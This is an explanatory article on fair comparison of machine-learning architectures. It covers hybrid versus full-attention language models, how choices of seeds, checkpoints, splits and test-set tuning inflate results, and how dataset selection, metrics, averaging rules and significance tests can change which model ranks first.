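| What the team matched | Weights, tokens and training recipe | Training speed, approximate size and most of the recipe |
| Layers replaced | Three in four full-attention layers | Three in four, all of which used sliding-window attention |

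Olmo 3, the model Olmo Hybrid was compared with, didn't use full attention in every layer either. Some of its layers used sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens.

Kimi Linear scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.2 for full attention. On eight long-text benchmarks, it averaged 54.5, compared with 52.2. Full attention scored higher on three of those eight benchmarks and tied on a mathematics test, although the abstract describes a sizeable lead for Kimi Linear "across all evaluated tasks".

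The tuning in a smaller study favoured full attention. Zhang and colleagues tuned hyperparameters for full-attention models with 0.65 to 1.7 billion active weights, then used the same settings for the hybrid. The full-attention models still needed about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same loss. Tuning the hybrid further might have increased its lead, although the team had already chosen its mix of layers by trying several ratios at the smallest size.

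The formulas fitted in that study also suggest that the lead shrinks with scale. With C as the training compute, they are:

full attention: loss = 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: loss = 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

Full attention starts slightly worse but improves slightly faster as compute, C, increases. The curves meet where C^0.0009 = 2.3092 / 2.2879, at C ≈ 30,000. One unit of C is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, the 1.4-trillion-token run used about 290 units. At 290 units, the formulas imply a compute advantage of about 1.08, down from 1.16.

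The crossing is too uncertain to use as a forecast. Rounding in the published exponents alone could put it anywhere from 11,000 to 107,000 units, and each curve is based on only five model sizes. The same uncertainty also makes it unsafe to assume that a 1.16-fold advantage will persist in much larger models.

Kimi Linear's lead over full attention on long text also depended on leaving position encoding, the signal that marks the order of the tokens, out of its attention layers. The design omits it because the recurrent layers already keep track of order. A version with the same recurrent layers but a standard position encoding averaged 51.8 on the long-text benchmarks, slightly below full attention.

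Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. Merrill and colleagues also report a 14.1-point gain on RULER, a long-text benchmark, at 64,000 tokens, but they had also changed the method for adapting the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the gain was 6 points (76.9 against 70.9).

Their scaling study used the same data and optimiser settings for both architectures. It fitted the formula:

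loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted for each architecture. A lower B means the model needs less data. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. If everything else were equal, the Transformer would need (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss.

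The confidence intervals for B didn't overlap when the exponents were fixed, but they mostly did when Merrill and colleagues let the exponents vary. At 10²² operations, the hybrid's loss was predicted to be 0.042 lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The 7-billion-weight run is therefore important evidence, even though it compares only one pair of models, because its result was close to what the formulas predicted.

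MiniMax's experience is a reason for caution about such leads. Its earlier hybrid models looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU. At a larger scale, the company found clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to combine several pieces of information. Its engineers built new tests for this and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they didn't know whether those tests would predict performance at even larger scales. MiniMax used full attention for its M2 model.

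MiniMax's article gives no scores, but VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports one result. On a word-extraction task with 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 90.0 with full attention to 72.0 with sliding windows. MiniMax's failures show that a hybrid can match full attention on familiar benchmarks and still be worse at something those benchmarks barely test. They don't refute the Kimi Linear or Olmo Hybrid results, because those models used different layers from MiniMax's hybrids.

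*Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. It finds that linear layers learn to recall information from earlier in a text far more slowly than attention does, and predicts that hybrids will keep needing some attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. Okpekpe and Orvieto similarly found that Mamba can solve recall tasks but is hard to train on them. Kimi Linear's own tests also suggest that hybrids need some attention. A hybrid with 3 recurrent layers per attention layer had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.65, better than full attention's 5.77, but one with 15 recurrent layers per attention layer had a perplexity of 5.82.

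Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that Kimi Linear's developers have since used a scaled-up version of the design in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The developers evidently think the design works at that size. But hybrids are also cheaper to run on long texts, so a company could reasonably choose one even if full attention scored slightly higher after the same training.

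## Validation sets, data splits, checkpoints and seeds

Even when two architectures have equal sizes and tuning budgets, researchers end up with many trained models of each. The models differ in their hyperparameters and seeds, and every run also leaves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Model selection is the rule for picking the one model whose score goes into the paper.

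Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, its validation score is a + v and its test score is a + t, where v and t depend on which examples happen to be in each set. If researchers pick the model with the highest validation score, its v is probably positive, so that score probably overstates its accuracy. Its test score is still unbiased, because t didn't affect the choice. If they pick by test score, the winner's t is probably positive, so the accuracy they report is probably too high.

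### The best of k noisy runs

If k independent runs have the same true average μ and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected best score is μ + cσ, where:

c = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ is the normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula describes the case where one of the k runs scores x and the other k − 1 score less.

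| Runs | c | Gain if the noise is 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

Wightman and colleagues' 100 runs of ResNet-50 fit this well. The scores had a mean of 79.72 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the best run should score about 79.97, and it scored 79.98.

A team that reports the best of ten runs for its own architecture and a single run for an equally good baseline can therefore expect a lead of 0.46 points. Giving both architectures ten runs removes the advantage only if they are equally noisy. If one has noise of 0.6 points and the other 0.3, reporting the best run adds an expected 0.92 points to the noisier one's score and 0.46 to the other's, so the noisier one can still expect to lead by 0.46.

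Differences in noise can be much larger than that. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) tests several models that make predictions from tables of data. On an insurance dataset, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0002 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 0.0060 for ModernNCA, a neural network. Reporting the best of ten runs would add about 0.0003 to XGBoost's score and 0.009 to ModernNCA's. On an e-commerce dataset, though, CatBoost, another tree method, varied about three times as much as the steadiest neural network.

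### Choosing the seed

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of choosing the best seed as part of a study of 2,047 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, the best of 10 seeds had an AUC 0.016 higher than average, and the best of 100 had an AUC 0.026 higher. The second gain is 1.6 times the first, as expected for normally distributed noise.

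Logistic regression gained nothing from picking the best seed, because its training produces the same model with every seed. Picking the best seed therefore favours random forests over logistic regression, even if both get 100 tries. In another of Roth's tests, changing only the seed reversed which method looked better about 10 per cent of the time.

The effect shrank as datasets grew. In an experiment that varied the number of rows, the best of ten seeds added 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000, 0.007 with 5,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. Roth used a different group of datasets for the two larger sizes, which may partly explain the sharp fall after 2,000 rows. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the gain from ten seeds was 0.045 in a separate experiment across the whole collection, almost three times the other estimate.

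Seeds can still matter when a dataset has more than 5,000 rows. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, ResNet-50's best and worst seeds were half a point apart. This gap also grows as more seeds are tried. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* cites a 2021 study in which Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on image classifiers and easily found outliers, although the average variation was low.

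### Tuning every model on the test set

Many well-known projects tune on the same data they use to report their scores, despite the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. One reason is that some benchmark organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers use the public validation set for both tuning and reporting. PyTorch's official ImageNet example evaluates the model on the validation set after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. The BERT paper restarted training several times on the smaller language tasks and kept the model that did best on the data used for its reported scores.

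*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measures how much harm this practice does. It tests eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, which makes 40 architecture–benchmark pairs. The benchmarks are two image datasets, MNIST-1D (a simplified version of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and three language tasks: RTE, MRPC and CoLA.

For each pair, they drew 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 models on each split, with random hyperparameters and seeds. They trained 36,000 models in all. From each group of 30, they picked one model by validation score and one by test score, then compared the two on the test set. The validation and test sets were the same size, so only the selection rule differed.

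| Benchmark | Gain from test-set tuning (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Change in ranking when all eight use it | Architectures that rise when they alone use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | None | 3 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | None | 1 of 8 |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | None | 5 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | One neighbouring pair swaps | 5 of 8 |
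| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | One neighbouring pair swaps | 4 of 8 |

Average scores rose for all 40 pairs, but in 35 of them the rise was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The gains were small partly because both rules often picked the same model. On CIFAR-10, test-set tuning brought no gain in 48 per cent of runs, nearly always for this reason.

Tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed the rankings, because all the scores rose by similar amounts. The top architecture stayed the same on every benchmark. The two pairs that swapped places had differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points, far less than the variation between runs.

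The gains from picking CIFAR-10 models by test score did not carry over to a separate collection of 2,000 similar photographs. On those photographs, the models picked by test score averaged 86.12 per cent and those picked by validation score averaged 86.16 per cent.

Comparing the gain from test-set tuning with run-to-run variation also makes the tuning seem less harmful than it is. Averaging more runs reduces random variation but not a consistent upward bias. A one-point gain would mislead anyone who needs to know how accurate a model will be in use, even if it doesn't change the ranking.

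The stable rankings are averages over 30 splits, but most papers use only one split. Within a single split, tuning on the test set instead of validation data reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 architecture pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Tuning on validation data but changing the split reversed 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. The choice of split therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of tuning data did.

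The study covers only random search, mostly with 30 trials. A researcher who looks at each test score before deciding what to try next could probably overfit the test set more. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about rankings, because most of the architectures' scores were too far apart for any selection rule to reorder them.

### Tuning only one model on the test set

The same experiment has a very different result when one architecture is tuned on the test set and the other seven on the validation set. The architecture tuned on the test set moved up at least one place in the ranking in 18 of the 40 cases, and one of the MNIST-1D networks went from third to first. Intharah and colleagues found this kind of unfairness in the SMOTE literature.

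The effect can be larger on a public leaderboard. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined 22 leaderboards with public test sets. The leaderboards are for predicting ADMET properties, which describe how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. The team built models from decision trees and chose their input features and hyperparameters once without using test scores and once by test score.

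The deliberately overfitted models reached the top three on 10 of the 22 leaderboards and came first on 5. The models that were not deliberately overfitted reached the top three on 2. On a leaderboard for liver injury, the overfitted model came second with an AUC of 0.942, while the other came sixteenth with 0.860. These gains are larger than most in the test-set tuning study, probably because the team also selected the input features by test score, which gave it many more opportunities to fit noise in the test set.

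Cheating did not always produce a high rank. On the bioavailability leaderboard, both versions came twenty-first. MapLight, a public model, was in the top three on 17 leaderboards. Tuning to individual test sets can't easily explain those results, because MapLight uses one fixed set of features for every property.

The audit also found two public entries with this fault, apparently by accident. A wrong function call had reshuffled all the data before tuning, which put some test molecules in the validation set. After the team corrected the call, one entry fell from first to third and the other from second to eighth. Some of the auditors work for Receptor.AI, whose own honest models the paper presents as an example of good practice. They therefore have an interest in finding fault with rivals, although anyone can check this error in the code.

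### Checkpoints and stopping rules

Keeping the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result, but usually by less than picking the best of k independent scores. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and make similar mistakes, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. With noise of 0.3 points and a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten checkpoints gains about 0.15 points instead of 0.46. Roth found that using test data to decide when to stop training raised the AUC by 0.008 on average.

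Stopping rules can distort a comparison even when nobody touches the test set. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, looked at networks that classify the items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They list the rules behind the original results of three architectures:

| Architecture | When training stops | Maximum passes through the data |
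|---|---|---|
| GCN | When the validation loss exceeds its average over the last 10 passes | 200 |
| MoNet | No early stopping | 1,000 or 3,000, depending on the dataset |
| GAT | When neither validation loss nor accuracy has improved for 100 passes | 100,000 |

GCN's stopping rule could end a run after a brief setback that would not end it under GAT's rule. Comparing the published scores therefore means comparing the stopping rules as well as the architectures.

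Shchur and colleagues retrained all the models on eight datasets with the same stopping rule and tuning procedure, using 100 random splits of each dataset and 20 sets of starting weights per split. GCN, the oldest and simplest of the three, had the best average. GAT came behind both GCN and MoNet, partly because of rare failures. On a dataset of photographic products from Amazon, 138 of GAT's 2,000 runs scored below 40 per cent, which pulled its mean down to 85.7, compared with 91.2 for GCN, although their medians were very close.

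Whether GAT deserves its low rank depends on how many times people can train it. A single run has a 7 per cent chance of producing a useless model, but someone who trains twice and keeps the model with the better validation score would end up with a useless one only about once in 200 attempts. The shared procedure may also have suited GAT badly, since the team chose each architecture's hyperparameters on two citation datasets and reused them on the other six.

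### Choosing the split

In these graph experiments, each model learned from just 20 labelled items per class, so it mattered a great deal which items they were. Researchers had been testing new architectures on the same fixed split of three citation datasets for years. Shchur and colleagues ran the models on that split and on another of the same size, with these accuracies:

| Dataset and split | GCN | GAT | MoNet |
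|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, standard split | 81.9 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Cora, another split | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| CiteSeer, standard split | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| CiteSeer, another split | 68.6 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| PubMed, standard split | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| PubMed, another split | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.7 |

The winner changed on all three datasets, though one alternative split is not enough to tell how often this happens. The averages over 100 splits are more informative, and the three architectures are within 1 point of each other on each dataset. A paper using either split could have reported a new best architecture when the three were practically tied.

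*Graph as a feature* (2024) notes that graph studies still often differ slightly in their splits and other settings, which makes it hard to tell which gains come from the architecture.

### Validation rules that suit some models

A random validation set is a good guide to test performance only if the test data resemble the training data. In domain generalisation, the test data differ by design. For example, a model might be trained to recognise objects in photographs, cartoons and paintings, then tested on sketches.

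Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that many papers in this field did not say how they had chosen their hyperparameters. They describe three possible rules:

- **Training-domain validation:** hold back some examples from each training domain and pick the model that does best on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- **Leave one domain out:** train without the cartoons and test on them, do the same for each other training domain, and pick the hyperparameters with the best average. This assumes that the new domain differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other.
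- **Oracle selection:** pick by accuracy on held-back examples from the new domain. In real use, nobody would have these examples.

The selection rule can decide which kind of model wins. Suppose colour helps to predict the label in the training domains but is misleading in the new one. Models that use colour will then tend to score better under training-domain validation, while oracle selection will favour models that ignore it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that such misleading clues may have lowered the scores of many specialised methods in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests. The paper proposes its own selection rule, so its argument may be biased, but the mechanism is plausible.

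Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with its own selection rule, and that researchers clearly label oracle results and never compare them with baselines selected another way. For their own oracle selection, they evaluated each method on the new domain only 20 times, once per set of hyperparameters, using only the final checkpoint.

They then compared nine training methods, including plain training on all the domains pooled together, and concluded that plain training did as well as the best specialised methods. Plain training also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 per cent on PACS, a dataset of pictures in four styles. However, they used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. The comparison among their own nine methods is better evidence, because the methods shared the same networks and had 20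 random configurations each.

Time causes a similar problem in tables of business data. A bank that predicts which customers will default trains a model on past customers and applies it to future ones. A random split mixes the two, so the model can learn from customers from the same month as those in the test set. *TabReD* (2024) identified 53 existing benchmark datasets that may have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. It introduced a new benchmark in which every dataset has timestamps.

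A random split may particularly favour models, such as ModernNCA, that predict by looking up similar rows, because the most similar rows often come from the same period. If researchers split off the test set by date but choose hyperparameters on a random validation set, they may still pick a model that relies too much on rows from the same period.

Roth found that random splits inflated AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, compared with training on the same amount of past data and predicting the future. Only 57 per cent of these datasets showed any inflation. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where the past should reveal little about the future, random splits gave no advantage.

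### The probability of outperforming

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) recommend varying every arbitrary choice: the split, the starting weights, the order of the examples, the random augmentation and, if possible, the hyperparameter search. When they changed one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights did.

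Most of the variation from redrawing the data comes from the limited size of the test set. For accuracy p on n test examples, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 68 per cent on 509 examples, roughly the situation on RTE in the test-set tuning study, gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The architectures in that study varied by 1.75 to 2.73 points.

Averaging many seeds on a single split does not remove this uncertainty. If k runs have standard deviation σ and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

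σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

More runs shrink only the first term. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand runs give about as much information as two independent ones. Varying more sources of randomness lowers the correlation and makes the average more reliable, even though individual scores may vary more.

A fresh hyperparameter search for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours in their experiments. Running one search, keeping its hyperparameters and varying everything else took 21 hours. The faster method is slightly biased, because the chosen hyperparameters may suit one split unusually well, but it was the best alternative they tested.

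To compare architectures A and B, a team then trains both on each of many splits and records the share of splits on which A scores higher. This share estimates the probability that A outperforms B. If both scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ and A's true lead is d, the probability is Φ(d / (σ√2)). If σ is 0.3 points, A wins 59 per cent of the time with a true lead of 0.1 points and 75 per cent of the time with a lead of 0.29 points.

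Bouthillier and colleagues put a confidence interval around this probability. They call A better if the whole interval lies above 0.5, which makes a tie unlikely, and if its upper end is above 0.75, so that a meaningful advantage remains possible. In simulations based on their five tasks, they compared three ways of deciding:

| Rule | False wins | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | About 10% | About 75% |
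| Compare averages of 50 runs, and require a lead as large as a typical published improvement | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, from 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

The threshold of 0.75 is a convention that worked well on these five tasks, and a different one might suit other fields better. The probability also doesn't reflect the size of each win. An architecture that usually wins narrowly but sometimes fails completely, as GAT did, could pass the test and still have a lower average score, so researchers should report the spread of scores too.

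Results from repeated splits are not independent, because the training sets overlap, so the usual formulas make confidence intervals too narrow. Roth checked nominal 95 per cent intervals from five-way cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and found that they contained the accuracy on a large held-back sample only 55 per cent of the time. Using the standard deviation of the five scores without dividing it by √5 raised this to about 87 per cent. For data that change over time, the splits should use several cut-off dates instead of random shuffles.

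The main obstacle is compute. The test-set tuning study treats 30 paired runs as the minimum for this kind of comparison, but few teams could train a language model with billions of weights even twice. Teams can still repeat the comparison many times with small models to learn roughly how much the scores vary. They can also state how many large runs they made and how they chose the one they reported.

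## Choosing which datasets, metrics and averages to report

Once a team has picked one trained model of each architecture, it has a table of scores with a row for each dataset and a column for each architecture. It then has to decide which datasets to report, which metric to use, which rival architectures to include, how to treat failed runs and how to average the scores. These decisions require no further training, so a team can try dozens of combinations in an afternoon, and any one decision can change which architecture ranks first.

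### Picking the datasets

Cherry-picking means reporting the datasets on which a method does well and leaving out the rest. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) used a deliberately useless method to show how misleading this can be. The archive they maintain is a large collection of labelled series, such as heartbeats, on which researchers test classifiers. A standard baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar training series, comparing the two point by point. Their method, FQT, does the same after discarding the first quarter of every series.

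On each of 20 datasets from the archive, FQT's error was 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points lower than the baseline's. These numbers are genuine, but the selection included every clear win the method had. Of all 85 datasets that the archive held before its 2018 expansion, FQT beat the baseline by at least one point on only 19, and all 19 were among the 20 chosen. On one of the omitted datasets, its accuracy was 23 points lower than the baseline's.

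Most readers would see that deleting a quarter of the data is a bad idea, but Dau and colleagues worry about more elaborate methods that also do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most. From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's curators gave researchers access only if they informally pledged to test on all of it. Some researchers tested on only a few datasets anyway, and the curators suspect that some of them did not cite the archive because they wanted to avoid attention.

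Using only some of the datasets can be reasonable. Dau and colleagues praise a team that tested on 17 and explained that it had picked datasets with few examples because its algorithm was slow. They don't accept lack of space as an excuse, because one scatter plot can show the results for any number of datasets.

Forecasting papers often use only a handful of datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods on 13 datasets and checked how well each method could rank on a favourable subset. With four chosen datasets, 46 per cent of the methods (6 of 13) could appear to be the best, and 77 per cent (10 of 13) could appear in the top three. Seven methods did not come first on any of the 715 possible sets of four. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming a false winner by about 40 per cent.

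### One dataset, one forecast length

A comparison can depend on a single dataset even if nobody has left any out. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in its hyperparameter searches. It found that slight changes to the setup or the metric could overturn the usual conclusion that newer models are better. This is the journal version of the study that also showed how a short input had held back DLinear. The examples below come from the 2025 preprint, a smaller comparison of five published models with about 3,500 trained networks.

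iTransformer had the lowest average error of the five, but it owed its lead to one dataset, MotorImagery. The models differed substantially on only two of the 14 datasets, and MotorImagery was one of them. A paper that included it would have crowned iTransformer, and a paper with the other 13 would not.

Researchers usually average the errors over the four standard forecast horizons. When Brigato and colleagues dropped one, any of three models could come first, depending on which horizon they dropped.

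Merging datasets can have a similar effect. Four popular forecasting datasets, known together as ETT, come from the same kind of electrical equipment. A model that loses on all four has four losses if a paper counts them separately, but only one if it averages them into a single row. Averaging the ETT results raised iTransformer's reported share of wins from 33.3 to 71.4 per cent. Merging is reasonable because four such similar datasets provide less evidence than four unrelated ones. But that reason applies equally when merging hurts the new model, so a team should decide whether to merge before it sees the scores.

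### Averages that disagree

Three common ways to summarise a table are the mean score, the mean rank (a model's average position across the datasets) and the number of wins. In this invented example, where higher scores are better, each gives a different winner among models P, Q and R.

| Dataset | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| 2 | 76 | 75 | 74 |
| 3 | 91 | 90 | 89 |
| 4 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
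| 5 | 60 | 62 | 80 |
| 6 | 86 | 88 | 87 |
| Mean score | 77.2 | 77.5 | **80.0** |
| Mean rank | 2.00 | **1.83** | 2.17 |
| Wins | **3** | 1 | 2 |

R has the highest mean because of its 18-point lead on dataset 5. Without that dataset, its mean would be the lowest of the three. Q has the best mean rank because it never comes last. P wins on the most datasets but comes last on the other three.

The right summary depends on what it will be used for. The mean suits someone who will face all six problems and cares about total accuracy, if a point of accuracy matters equally on each. It works badly for errors measured on different scales, because the dataset with the largest numbers dominates. Ranks avoid this but treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 18. Win counts ignore everything below first place, so they can favour an erratic model over a dependable one.

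Brigato and colleagues' results show the same disagreement. To demonstrate how to test a new model rigorously, they built a sixth model, iPatch, which combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. Lower values are better in both rows.

| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer | iPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.797 | 0.738 | 0.570 | 2,408 | 0.712 | 0.604 |
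| Mean rank | 3.71 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.07 |

iTransformer has the lowest mean error and ties for the worst mean rank. TimeMixer's enormous mean comes from failed runs on one dataset of currency exchange rates, while its mean rank is ordinary, because a disastrous result on one dataset can only put it last there. Someone who needs a reliable model should care about those failures, and the rank nearly hides them. But the mean hides how TimeMixer did everywhere else.

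### Adding and removing rivals

Another weakness of mean ranks is that a team can change the order of two models by adding or removing a third. Brigato and colleagues also published how often each model beat each of the others, so the ranks can be recalculated without iPatch. iTransformer, PatchTST and TimeXer would then tie for first place at 2.93. Adding iPatch drops iTransformer to joint last, although none of its scores has changed, because iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets and each of the other models on only seven or eight.

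A simpler way to make a model rank first is to leave out a strong rival. Without iTransformer, TimeXer would have the lowest mean error in the five-model comparison. Brigato and colleagues also criticise a 2024 benchmark by Shao and colleagues, which concluded that linear models forecast better when the data have no clear pattern. The analysis behind that conclusion left out PatchTST, which performed about as well as the linear models in the benchmark's full results. When Brigato and colleagues compared PatchTST with DLinear on the same dataset, PatchTST performed better.

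### A median that changed the winner

In one drug discovery comparison, which of two methods ranked higher depended on whether the table showed a median or a mean. CHEESE searches for molecules that resemble a known drug in three dimensions. Its developers tested it on LIT-PCBA, a benchmark with 15 target proteins. They scored it by enrichment factor, which is how many times more active molecules a method puts in the top 1 per cent of its list than random ordering would.

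For one set of tests, CHEESE's developers reported only the median score over the 15 targets. By that measure, CHEESE's shape-based version beat a simple baseline, which compares the small fragments that molecules contain, by 1.80 to 1.31. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) calculated the mean from the same published scores, and the baseline won by 2.49 to 2.18.

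The mean is no more trustworthy here. The baseline scored 16.67 on one target whose test portion has only six active molecules, which means it found one of them. Without that target, the shape-based version also has the higher mean, 2.33 to 1.48, so a single molecule decided which method led. Huang and colleagues recommend reporting both the mean and the median, and dividing each score by the highest one possible for its target. The scores for the separate targets are more useful still, because they show why the two averages disagree.

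Charts can mislead in a similar way. A radar chart gives each dataset its own spoke and draws each model as a loop around the centre. Brigato and colleagues drew the same errors at different scales and found that the absolute scale exaggerated trivial gaps between models on some datasets and hid large ones on others, including MotorImagery. The iTransformer paper used a radar chart with absolute scales.

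### One benchmark analysed 288 ways

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much these choices together could change the outcome of a single study. They reanalysed a 2020 benchmark that compared 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, using 18 datasets that combine clinical and molecular measurements. Some of them had helped run this benchmark, which was neutral in that it was not designed to promote a new method.

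They varied four decisions, each with options that a reasonable researcher might choose:

- **Datasets:** all 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients or those with few.
- **Metric:** the integrated Brier score, which measures how accurate the predicted survival probabilities are, or the C-index, which only measures whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk.
- **Failed runs:** four ways to fill in missing scores.
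- **Averaging:** the mean, the median, the mean rank or the number of wins.

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one combination, and another four ranked second at best. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, ignores all information about the individual patient but still ranked third in at least one. Ten methods, including some that ranked first in other combinations, came last or tied for last at least once.

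The treatment of failed runs can decide a close contest. On the Brier score, perfect predictions get 0 and random predictions get 0.25. Suppose one method averages 0.15 on the 70 per cent of its runs that finish, and a rival that never fails averages 0.16. If the team ignores the failures, the first method wins. If the team counts each failure as a random prediction, the first method's score rises to 0.18 and it loses. Nießl and colleagues note that many benchmark papers don't include the rule used.

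They also simulated a milder bias, since no honest researcher would search all 288 combinations for a favoured method's best result. Starting from the original study's choices, they went through the four decisions in turn and kept whichever option gave the chosen method its best rank. Eight methods reached their best rank from any combination this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 methods needed at most two changes, each of which researchers could justify in a sentence.

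The choice of metric and datasets influenced the rankings most. Once both were fixed, changing the averaging rule or the treatment of failures usually made much less difference, although switching from the mean to the median caused some of the largest single jumps. Smaller random subsets of the datasets gave more extreme rankings. A team that can commit to only a few decisions in advance should therefore start with the metric and the datasets.

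A method that uses only clinical information, such as a patient's age, came first or second in about half of the combinations, so the rankings were not completely arbitrary. Nießl and colleagues point out that many of the differences in performance were small, and a ranking doesn't show the size of a difference. An architecture with a big lead on most datasets would be much more likely to keep its rank. They suggest that benchmark papers report how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices, which is already common in applied research and takes little extra computation.

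### Significance tests

A significance test asks how often luck alone would produce a result at least as striking as the one observed. The Friedman test does this for several models on several datasets. It starts from the assumption that the models are equally good, so that every order is equally likely on each dataset. With k models, all the mean ranks should then be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they stray:

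F = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

N is the number of datasets, Rⱼ is the mean rank of model j, and the sum runs over all the models.

For Brigato and colleagues' six models on 14 datasets, the expected mean rank is 3.5 and the factor in front of the sum is 4. The squared differences from 3.5 add up to 0.286, so F is 4 × 0.286 = 1.14. If the models were equally good, F would average 5 and would be at least 1.14 about 95 per cent of the time (p = 0.95). The test therefore gives no reason to think that iPatch's mean rank of 3.07, which looks like a win in a table, is due to more than luck.

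The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each one wins. If the models are equally good, each dataset is like a coin toss. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, which Brigato and colleagues report as significant, with a p-value of 0.05. An exact calculation puts the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, at 0.057, so the result is borderline. Six models also make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, an average of 0.86 pairs would have a split at least that uneven by chance. However, iPatch is a modified version of iTransformer, so this was the natural pair to test.

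A result that isn't significant does not prove that two models are equal, because tests on so few datasets can miss real improvements. For example, a model that truly beats its rival on 70 per cent of datasets has only about a 36 per cent chance of winning at least 11 out of 14. These tests also treat the datasets as independent, so a group of near-copies such as ETT can make the evidence look stronger than it is. And if one model was tuned and the other was not, a test may detect a real difference that comes from the tuning.

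The tests' most important assumption is that nobody chose the datasets by looking at the results. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) calculated how often such a choice produces a false positive. If a new method is no better than the old one, and its advocate tests both on N datasets but reports only the most favourable result, the chance that this result is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95^N, or 64 per cent for 20 datasets.

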